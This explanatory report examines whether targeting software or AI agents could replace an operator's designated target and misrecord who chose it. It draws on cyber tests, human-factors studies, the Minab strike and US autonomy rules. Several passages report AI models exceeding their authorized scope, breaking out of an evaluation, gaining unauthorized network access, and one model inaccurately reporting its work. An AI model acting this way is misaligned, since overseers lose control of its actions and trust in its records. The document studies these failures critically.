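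Both results could be correct, because a model might stay within its limits on most everyday programming tasks and still exceed them more often than its predecessor on one kind of difficult security exercise. If so, a good score for obedience on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee obedience on another. Which model a military buyer thought safer would have depended on whether they had only OpenAI's results, which favored the newer model, or only AISI's, which favored the older.

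AISI's main caveat is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. It might have been less careful if it treated the targets as unreal. AISI still thinks the model might attempt the same behavior outside a simulation. Related incidents have happened on real networks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

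Anthropic disclosed the same month that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Someone had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the open internet. Some of the intrusions may therefore have been closer to mistaken identity than to disobedience, as when a weapon attacks the wrong object under the right track number.

### A model that misreported its own work

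The scenario also requires a false account of what happened. OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization, or on how it reported its work to users. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

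This is the only case here in which one AI system reportedly both exceeded its authority and misdescribed its actions. The public accounts do not show that it did both in the same test, and none describes the model attributing its own choice to a user. A false claim to have finished a job would put an error in the record, but it wouldn't shift blame onto a particular person.

The evidence is also thin. The details come mainly from Jain's interview with The Wall Street Journal, which did not name the two safety evaluations on which the model had done worse than its predecessor, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Without failure rates, readers cannot tell whether the misreporting was common or rare. Still, OpenAI held the model back despite having a commercial reason to release it, so the company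 probably did not exaggerate the problem.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Jain also described a trade-off: the model had become less likely to stop before it finished a task, but OpenAI finds it difficult to train a model that pushes through obstacles and stays within its permissions. In a military system, an operator's target designation can be such an obstacle. In the worked example, the order to attack A prevents the software from choosing a target with a lower expected loss.

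### What the cyber tests imply for weapons

The argument for taking these results seriously is that the faults are not specific to computer hacking. The models had a goal, several ways to reach it, and an instruction in ordinary language that limited which ways they could use. A language model told to protect a town and an airfield, but to deal with missile A first, would be in a similar position. It could decide that missile B was more urgent, treat an automated acknowledgment as consent, and summarize the engagement inaccurately.

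Most of the software that picks targets in weapons today is nothing like the systems in the AISI results. An assignment program doesn't read instructions, and it can send the interceptor to B because its programmers left the operator's designation out of the calculation. A drone's image recognition software scores objects and doesn't converse with anyone. Such software can attack the wrong thing, but the AISI results don't show how often it would.

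Weapons can also differ from the cyber tests in how they enforce permissions. AISI's rewritten instructions stated the limit in a sentence, which the model could still violate. Weapon designers can put the limit outside the model, for example in a launcher that cannot fire at any target without a valid approval. If they leave it in the model's instructions, the cyber tests become a much closer comparison.

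Training is another difference, though it is hard to say whether it would make a weapon more or less likely than these models to override its operator. Developers train general-purpose models on long tasks that reward persistence. A military developer could train a model to treat the operator's choice as final, or could reward it for minimizing total damage and unintentionally teach it to ignore that choice. AISI had switched off the safeguards and drawn on earlier incidents to find this behavior, so 29.2 percent is not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra exceeds its scope in ordinary use or of how often a weapon would change its target.

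The most useful evidence would be a test that gives a language model an air-defense task with a target designated by an operator, makes another target score better, and counts how often the model keeps to the operator's choice. There appears to be no public test of this kind from 2025 or 2026. Autenrieb and Ostermann's 2025 simulation came close, but no operator designated a target in it. A conventional optimizer with the designation set as a fixed constraint would follow it whenever the constraint could be met, so a language model would have to follow it almost every time to compete.

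Military staff already use language models elsewhere in the chain of command, as the false intelligence report about the Chinese ship showed. The cyber results would apply most directly to an AI agent with access to an operator's console. Such an agent would have much the same freedom as the models AISI tested. Unless it had its own account, every target it entered would appear in the log under the operator's name.

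## Would an operator notice that the target had changed?

An operator probably would not reliably notice a changed target unless the display highlighted it. In laboratory tests, people have often failed to notice when something they had just chosen was swapped for something else, and people watching military displays have often missed changes to the symbols. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that secretly changed a target designated by a trained air-defense crew, so the evidence comes from tests that resemble only part of that situation.

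### Choices that someone else swapped

The closest test is Johansson, Hall and colleagues' *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), in which 120 people saw pairs of photographs of women and chose the face they found more attractive. Each person judged 15 pairs. On three of them, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

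The results exclude two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter had performed it badly. The other 118 noticed 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 percent, when they happened. Interviews afterwards raised the total to 26 percent at most. Even that figure is generous, because it includes people who picked out a swapped photograph only after the researchers had described the trick.

People who could take as long as they liked noticed slightly more swaps than people who had two or five seconds. The similarity of the two faces made no overall difference.

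In earlier experiments, the same researchers had used a computer screen, which is closer to an operator's console. Twenty people chose between two abstract patterns, which changed places while the cursor was moving toward them, hidden by a brief flash. Participants detected 19 percent of these swaps. When the researchers used faces instead, two other groups detected 32 and 37 percent. Eye tracking in one of those groups confirmed that people had looked at the pictures before and after choosing.

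Participants also explained choices they had never made. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between these explanations and those for genuine choices. Some participants cited features that only the swapped-in face had. Johansson and colleagues call the whole effect "choice blindness".

In the earlier examples of the false log, the operator insists that he picked missile A. A real operator might instead accept the log's record that he picked B and give a sensible reason for it, such as the need to keep the airfield open. The inquiry would then have a false log and a witness who mistakenly confirmed it.

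An investigator could reduce this risk by asking for the operator's reasons before showing him the log. In the experiment, some people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen. Similarly, if an operator says he wanted to protect the town, he is giving a reason for choosing A, even if the log shows a different target.

A trained crew would probably do better than these participants in some respects. The participants' choice of face had no consequences, while an operator who picks target A because it is heading for a town can check that reason against the new target. Participants also had no reason to expect a trick. Johansson and colleagues were sure that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them, and assumed that anyone who noticed one swap would probably be suspicious afterwards. Crews that train with planted target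 changes should therefore notice more of them, although the effect might fade over months of uneventful duty.

In other respects the crew has a harder job than the participants, who did one thing at a time and were looking at the swapped photograph while they explained their choice. On an air-defense display, A and B may be symbols that are identical except for their numbers.

Operators' confidence is a poor guide to how they would perform. Of the participants who had noticed none of the swaps, 84 percent believed they would notice one if it happened to them.

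### Changes on a military display

Change blindness is a failure to see a change in a scene when something briefly draws attention away. DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues studied it in tasks like those of naval command staff, who search displays, talk on voice channels and work their controls at the same time (*Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, 2004). On nearly a third of the trials, participants needed two or more attempts to identify which of the eight objects of interest on the display had changed.

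The true share of missed changes was probably somewhat higher, because a participant who missed the change and guessed at random would still have picked the right object one time in eight. The repeated attempts also imply that participants knew there was a change to find, which an operator would not know if the target were changed silently.

Interruptions make detection much worse. In 2003, Paula Durlach, a psychologist at the US Army Research Institute, presented an experiment in which people detected fewer than half of the changes to an icon when the change coincided with the end of another task. An operator could miss a change of target in the same way if he closes a message just as the software moves the interceptor from A to B.

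Changes are also harder to notice when several happen at once. *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display* describes a test in which people monitored a military map. They noticed a change 79.6 percent of the time when it happened alone and 69.3 percent when two others happened at the same time. They caught all three changes only 37 percent of the time.

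That result is close to what simple multiplication gives, since 0.693 × 0.693 × 0.693 is about 0.33. If a recalculation during a mass attack moves ten interceptors at once, and an operator has a 69.3 percent chance of noticing each move, the same arithmetic gives him less than a 3 percent chance of noticing all ten.

People in the map test were also better at noticing icons that appeared than icons that disappeared. If the interceptor were reassigned, the display might draw a new line from it to B and erase the line to A. The operator would be more likely to notice the new line than the missing one, even though the missing line shows that the town has lost its defense.

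Better displays could help. Durlach suggested a tool that lists the changes made during an interruption, so that the operator doesn't have to work them out. In a later air-warfare simulation, a list of recent changes helped people whose only job was to spot changes, but people who also had to defend a ship missed more changes with the list than without it. Designers would therefore have to test such a tool with busy crews. A single warning when the system abandons a live, designated target would take less of the operator's attention than a full list.

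### When the software recommends the change

An operator may see that the target has changed and approve the change because he assumes the software's choice is justified. Researchers call following a machine's wrong recommendation a commission error, and failing to notice a problem because the machine gave no warning an omission error. Both are forms of automation bias.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, applied the idea to urgent military decisions in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that highly automated aids suit rigid tasks in which they are very unlikely to fail, but are a poor fit for military command, where conditions keep changing and no aid can be perfectly reliable. Her argument explains why a hurried operator might approve the wrong target, but it doesn't show how often a trained crew would.

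A later experiment came closer to an announced change of target. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues asked people to tell enemies from civilians in a difficult visual task. After each decision, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants reversed their decision in most cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially. They weren't trained soldiers, and the images left them unsure of their first answer, so an operator who knows that A is heading for a hospital should be harder to persuade.

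*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with a much broader sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable.

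A short introductory course on AI might therefore make a crew more trusting without making it better at judging the software. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so those who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways. The respondents were also members of the public answering a survey. An air-defense crew has far more practice at identifying aircraft, but much of that practice may be with software that is usually right, as it was for the Patriot crews of 2003.

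Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues tested possible remedies in simulated flight tasks. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), people made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or for their overall performance. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), training about the bias made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the machine, but no better at noticing events that the machine had failed to report. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone.

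That kind of training would help least when the machine substitutes a target without reporting it, which is when the operator most needs help. It would be more useful when a system openly proposes a bad change. The result for crews also weakens the intuitive idea that a second person at the console would catch what the first one missed.

Professional experience isn't complete protection either. *Automation Bias* (Mosier and colleagues, 1998) found that airline pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But pilots also tended to "remember" expected warning signs that the simulator had never shown. An operator might similarly recall a prompt that made him choose B, although no prompt appeared.

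Accountability probably works by giving people a reason to look harder. It can't help an operator whose console has nothing to find.

### The school in Minab

Two incidents from the 2026 war with Iran show how approval can fail outside the laboratory. In both, people approved an action based on wrong information. Neither involved target re-selection, because no machine replaced a target that a person had designated.

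On 28 February, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The article, a Bloomberg investigation, draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry.

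The error started with data that people had compiled. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by about 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but the system they used was not connected to the database used for targeting.

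The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds, citing The New York Times, that targeting officials had relied on satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. That age is hard to reconcile with the other dates, since an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The images may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show them.

So far, this supports the former officials who told Albergotti that people, not AI, were to blame. But officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry criticized how some Central Command staff used the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software at the center of the targeting process. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data. Before the attack, staff used it to do in several minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours. Some expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though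 it is unclear why.

Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise.

The two explanations are compatible. Some people left a wrong label in the database, and others relied on software to catch the mistake, although the software may never have been meant to do so. This resembles an omission error, in which people take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

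The same misunderstanding could defeat a long chain of approvals. US targeting traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If each of these six had an independent 50 percent chance (an invented figure) of spotting a wrong target, the error would get past all of them once in 64 times. But if they all rely on the same database entry, and each assumes that someone or something else has checked it, six approvals may catch few more errors than one. Nobody has published what each reviewer of the Minab site saw.

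Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) cites CNN for the claim that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an obvious interest in the claim. If the claim is accurate, better detection alone would not have saved the school, because commanders had a warning and went ahead. The remedy would then be a rule against striking a target until someone has resolved the warning.

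Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have questioned the target, but few were left. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their units by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was optional, and it is unclear whether it would have raised doubts.

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If Central Command's remaining specialist had spent ten minutes on each, the work would have taken almost seven days without a break.

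Palantir has since added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag any factors that would rule it out and any inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that Palantir could have built such a check before the war if someone had asked for one, though it doesn't prove that the earlier software was defective.

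How well the checks work is harder to judge, because the anonymous source gave no figures for missed errors or false alarms. Such a check would have caught the Minab error only if it had access to evidence such as newer images or the 2019 remarks, which were in a separate system. The new features also give staff a better reason to expect Maven to find mistakes, so they may look less carefully for the ones it misses.

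Official findings remain incomplete. A United Nations fact-finding mission, whose report is not binding, concluded in September 2026 that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd.

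The Pentagon had still not released its own report by mid-October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources who said that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, though the timing was not final. A provision in the House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. For months, officials have described the inquiry as nearly complete, but the Pentagon maintains that it is ongoing. Because the 30 days would start only at completion, the Pentagon would have considerable control over when the committee received the report.

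Until the report comes out, the public account of Maven's role depends mainly on officials who would not give their names.

### The Chinese ship

Officials found in time that the intelligence report about a Chinese ship was false. On 18 September 2026, CNN gave more detail about how the chatbot had produced it. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays CNN's account that the analyst had asked about intelligence on the ship's manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii. The chatbot drew on classified signals intelligence. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

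According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), one of CNN's sources described the report as "entirely false", but CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying. Central Command did not immediately comment. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the chatbot invented the cargo or misread something real.

Reading the report more slowly might not have helped a commander notice the false statement, because it could have been consistent with the rest of the text. Officials had to look into where the statement came from.

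The officials may have looked harder because boarding a Chinese ship was a single, obviously dangerous operation. The school was one target among more than a thousand, and its label was years old and familiar. The officials also had time to investigate while aircraft were already in the air. An air-defense operator who has five seconds to approve a change of target can't trace the history of the data behind it.

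### What approval can detect when the screen is wrong

An operator who approves an attack can catch an error only if the screen conflicts with what he remembers, what he intends or what he knows from other sources.

| What has gone wrong | What the operator sees | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The software has moved the interceptor to B, and the display shows it | B where A used to be | His memory of choosing A, or a warning |
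| The software has moved the interceptor to B, but the display has not changed | A | Data from outside the display |
| Two tracks have swapped numbers | The track number he approved | Independent sensor data |
| The database describes a school as a military site | A military site | Newer images or knowledge of the place |

The experiments on choice blindness and change blindness apply to the first row, where an attentive operator might notice that the target had changed. In the other rows, an operator could study the screen at length and still approve the attack without knowing about the change.

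Even when the error is visible, operator approval may remove fewer wrong targets than people expect. Suppose that 2 of every 100 proposed attacks are aimed at the wrong target, and that the operator approves every correct proposal. If he catches 26 percent of the wrong ones, the highest overall estimate from the main face experiment, about 1.5 percent of the attacks he approves will still be wrong. If he catches 80 percent, roughly the rate for a single change on the military map, the share falls to 0.4 percent. If the screen shows target A while the interceptor is going to target B, he catches none, and the share stays at 2 percent. The initial 2 percent is invented and the detection rates come from other tasks, so these numbers illustrate the problem but don't predict how a real crew would perform.

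Asking the operator to approve again doesn't help if the request still shows A when the actual target is B. Adding a second officer doesn't help either if his console uses the same software, because he will see the same wrong target. The crew needs information from an independent source, such as a second radar that tracks the interceptor. If A and B are far apart, that radar could show within seconds of launch that the interceptor is heading for B. The crew could then redirect it, if it accepts new commands in flight. If A and B are close together, the two courses may look the same until it is too late to redirect the interceptor.

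## What do military rules on human control guarantee?

US military rules require weapons to allow for human judgment, but they don't require a person to choose or approve every target. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It permits weapons that meet its conditions to select and attack targets by themselves. Contrary to common belief, it doesn't require a human in the loop for every weapon, and that phrase doesn't appear in it.

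The central requirement of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons is that designers must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who studies a raid and then switches a Phalanx gun to automatic has used judgment about force, even though no person will pick any of the gun's targets. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2023 revision kept this wording.

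The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Keeping it loose is sensible because a planner with two days to study a building can exercise far more judgment than a crew with one minute to stop a missile, so no single level would suit both. But the looseness also means that a manufacturer accused of leaving too little room for judgment can nearly always reply that the level was appropriate.

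### What designers have to do

The directive requires a weapon to complete each attack within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. This is the closest the directive comes to forbidding software from switching targets without telling the operator. If the operator's choice of missile A counts as one of the constraints, software that would send the interceptor to missile B instead must hold fire or ask him.

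But the clause explicitly mentions only time and area. A manufacturer could argue that an interceptor complied if it destroyed B within the permitted time and area. Scharre also notes that the 2023 text softened the duty behind this clause by requiring testing and training to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave this way, rather than to "ensure" it.

The operator's display must be easy for trained people to understand, show which actions the person performs and which the system performs, and give "transparent feedback on system status". System status is best read as including the current target, because the stated purpose of the display rules is to let operators make informed decisions about engaging targets. On a narrower reading, a message that the interceptor has launched would be enough. No clause requires a warning when the target changes, and the experiments on change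 blindness suggest that a busy operator could easily miss a change even if the display showed it accurately.

The directive is even weaker on records. It calls for technology and data that relevant personnel can audit, and it repeats the "traceable" principle, but it has no rule on recording who or what chose each target.

The directive requires minimizing the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The glossary defines this as reaching "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. This is a weaker duty than preventing unintended engagements, which is how people often describe it. Some qualification of this kind is unavoidable, since any weapon that fires could hit the wrong thing.

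A larger gap lies in the definition of an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators had not meant US forces to target. Striking an airliner or a school clearly fits. Destroying missile B fits less clearly, because B was hostile and any commander would have been glad to see it destroyed. Although the operator meant this interceptor for A, he never intended to let B through. On a literal reading, the town's only interceptor could be used on B without that counting as an unintended engagement.

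The testing rules are more demanding. Testers have to examine hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an adaptive adversary, and look for unexpected behavior. After a weapon enters service, its owner has to watch for changes in its design or surroundings that require more tests.

How much testing helps depends on the situations testers set up. A test with one target can't reveal a substitution. Testers would need at least two live targets, and would have to designate one that the assignment program wouldn't have chosen. Even then, they could miss a rare fault. If the software abandoned the designated target in one of every 200 engagements, there would be about a 61 percent chance that 100 such tests would all miss the fault (0.995^100).

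The 2012 directive also required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform, after losing its communications link, would not select and attack targets that an authorized operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 text contains no such rule. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, so a broken link now comes under the general duty to minimize failures. The duty to stop or get operator input still applies, but a weapon without a link can meet it only by stopping.

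The drafters may have thought the old rule redundant, because a semi-autonomous weapon that picks new targets no longer meets the definition of one. But that definition depends on what designers intend the weapon to do, whereas the old rule prohibited certain behavior.

### Does replacing the target make a weapon autonomous?

The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. Because the first definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do and the second on what it can do, a weapon that is meant to stay with the operator's target but is able to switch to another could meet both.

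Which label fits best depends on why the target changed and on what exactly the operator selected.

| What the operator selected | What the software does | Best label |
|---|---|---|
| Missile A | Moves to B, as programmers designed it to | Autonomous |
| Missile A | Moves to B because of a coding error | Semi-autonomous, but it has failed |
| Missiles A and B, as a group | Decides which to attack | Semi-autonomous |
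| Any ballistic missile | Decides which to attack | Autonomous |

When the switch is deliberate, there is a strong case for calling the weapon "autonomous." The directive defines target selection as identifying a target or group for engagement, and an assignment program does that when it picks B. The operator's earlier choice doesn't change this, because he didn't choose B. Semi-autonomous weapons may prioritize targets, but only among those an operator has already selected.

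A fault that makes a weapon switch targets does not make it an autonomous weapon, just as a rifle does not become one by going off when someone drops it. The directive counts coding errors as a cause of failure. This argument is weaker once engineers know about the fault. If they receive reports of abandoned targets and leave the code unchanged, they can hardly claim to intend the weapon to attack only what the operator selects.

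The last two rows of the table depend on a definition added in 2023. A "specific target group" has to be a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a general class or type of target. Scharre calls this the most significant clarification in the revision. Under this definition, a crew could select every missile on the screen and let the software divide the interceptors among them without the weapon counting as autonomous. A missile launched ten seconds later would not be in the group, because nobody had selected it. If the software added each new arrival to the approved group by itself, it would be selecting targets.

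A launcher usually fires at whatever target the control software selects. Neither can both select a target and fire at it, so neither is autonomous on its own. Together they form an autonomous system, and reviewers should treat them as one. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which includes the related equipment that a weapon needs to be self-sufficient, and Patriot's launchers are useless without their control software.

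The directive also defines an operator as a person, so a target that software picks can't count as one an operator selected, even if the software enters it under the operator's login.

Under a separate provision, homing missiles that lock onto a target after launch remain semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only selected targets in the area it searches. A seeker with a four-degree field of view covers an area about 2 kilometers wide at a range of 30 kilometers. If B is 800 meters from A, the seeker can detect both, and the crew may have no way to exclude B.

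A weapon whose seeker homes in on B by mistake still counts as semi-autonomous, because the procedures only have to make that mistake unlikely, not impossible. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to a seeker programmed to compare A with B and pursue the more dangerous one.

The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover Maven, the command-and-control program that staff used to prepare target lists in the Iran war. This is true however much Maven influenced what US forces attacked.

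A program at a regional headquarters that sends target assignments to many missile batteries is a harder case. If the crew at each battery approves the target, an operator has selected it and the weapon stays semi-autonomous, although that approval may be a weak check if the crew sees only what headquarters sends. If the batteries fire on the program's order without anyone's approval, the program functions as weapon control software, and reviewers should treat it as part of the weapon. The manufacturer could still describe it as planning software and argue that the directive doesn't apply. A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a system needs senior approval, but the directive gives it no test for what counts as part of a weapon system.

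Others have also found the terms hard to apply. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that their definitions need an update.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before it enters service. Among other things, the officials have to verify that the weapon's logic for selecting targets accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. If the weapon's algorithms, mission or intended targets later change substantially, it has to go through the process again.

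Most missile defense is exempt from the senior review but must still meet the design, display and testing rules. The exemption covers weapons that an operator supervises, that attack equipment and not people, and that defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks, which use enough missiles or aircraft to overwhelm the defenders. Since 2023, the weapon no longer has to be located with the people it defends.

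The label "autonomous" therefore matters less for missile defense than one might expect from the arguments about it. A Patriot battery that re-selects targets on its own may be autonomous and still not need the three officials' approval.

Someone could challenge the exemption on two grounds. The first is that it applies only if an operator supervises the weapon, meaning its design must let him end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. He can't do that if he doesn't know the interceptor is no longer heading for A, so a battery that hides the change arguably isn't supervised. The manufacturer would reply that the battery has a working stop button.

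The exemption's other gap is that it mentions installations and platforms but not towns. Read literally, it covers defending the airfield against B but may not cover defending the town against A. The drafters probably did not intend this, since Patriot units have protected cities since 1991.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Scharre notes that under the 2023 text, any one of the approving officials can apparently request a waiver, whereas the old text named them jointly.

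Breaking Defense (2023) reported that advocates and experts saw no major new limits in the Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons and liked it for turning a vague review process into a usable one. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change, and for that reason called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns about these weapons. Both sides agree that the directive sets conditions for approving autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether the Pentagon should approve them at all.

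### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. As of early December, no public text of an update is known. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without publishing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the current rules could be secret. The 2023 directive is the latest public version, but outsiders can't be certain that it is still in force.

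The memorandum describes the new version only in rough terms. The update must ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI deliberately and that the systems it adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This requirement could support a strict rule against silent substitution, because the memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, and software that overrides an operator's designation doesn't respect that operator's authority.

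Its other definitions are easier to satisfy, and neither requires anyone to approve a target. A system is "steerable" if people can shape its behavior to pursue given objectives, and "controllable" if they can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An assignment program that moves the interceptor to B is steerable, since programmers gave it the objective of reducing expected loss. It may also be controllable if engineers can correct the code after the town has been hit.

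The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable, but the obligations it lists in that passage concern free speech, surveillance and civil liberties. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the policy as a way to adopt AI faster while ensuring responsible use. EPIC, a privacy group, replies in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Its complaint is about civil liberties more than weapons.

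Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a crew from losing its software during an attack. It would also make it very hard for a company to enforce its own limits on autonomous weapons by cutting off access, which leaves the Pentagon's rules as the main restraint.

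### The case for loosening the rules

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to spread drones and other autonomous systems across the military, saying "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns rules on human judgment.

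National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous systems, including ones that fire weapons, by fiscal year 2028.

The argument for fewer reviews is strongest for cheap attack drones. The local-defense exemption doesn't cover them, and developers may rewrite their software every few weeks to keep up with enemy jamming. If each substantial change to an autonomous drone's algorithms needs two rounds of approval by senior officials, the drone could be obsolete before it reaches a unit. The argument is much weaker for missile defense, because the directive already exempts most such systems from the senior review. The speed of combat also doesn't justify less testing beforehand, since a crew with one minute to act has more need of a thoroughly tested system.

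ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo, signed by Hegseth on 28 September, that sets out a faster process for counter-drone weapons, which are closely related to missile defense. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a weapon. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The Pentagon said the memo doesn't change the rules on operational use. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had reissued the memo.

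Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, since a base without a working defense may lose people to the next drone. The ban on repeated reviews is more worrying for software that learns. Retraining an image classifier can change which target a system selects, but the service reviews the system again only if someone regards the retraining as a material change. Officials also have an incentive to approve requests, because anyone who rejects one has to sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force.

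Critics have some evidence that the Pentagon doesn't always follow its own guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, published a survey of officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

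The survey was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps. The tenets come from a memo and aren't binding rules. But Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so answering "don't know" would be a serious problem if any of those three projects is a weapon. The division that manages education on the tenets had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to hire more.

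### What the Senate has proposed

The Pentagon can rewrite a directive whenever it likes. A law would be harder to change, and the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defense policy bill in June 2026. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to give it substance. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would need:

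- supervision by human operators;
- a way for people to intervene or end an attack;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of target-selection data and logic.

The draft would also write the existing review process into law and create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it is not a measure against autonomy.

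The rule on records would help a wrongly blamed operator more than anything in the 2023 directive. If the system had to keep the figures behind each choice, an investigator could see why the interceptor had gone to B. But the system could keep its data and logic without recording whether a person or a program made the choice. Lawmakers could require that record by adding one sentence.

The repository would help only with events that someone recognizes as failures, and a false log entry could prevent that.

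Testing is another weak point. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as anticipated, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

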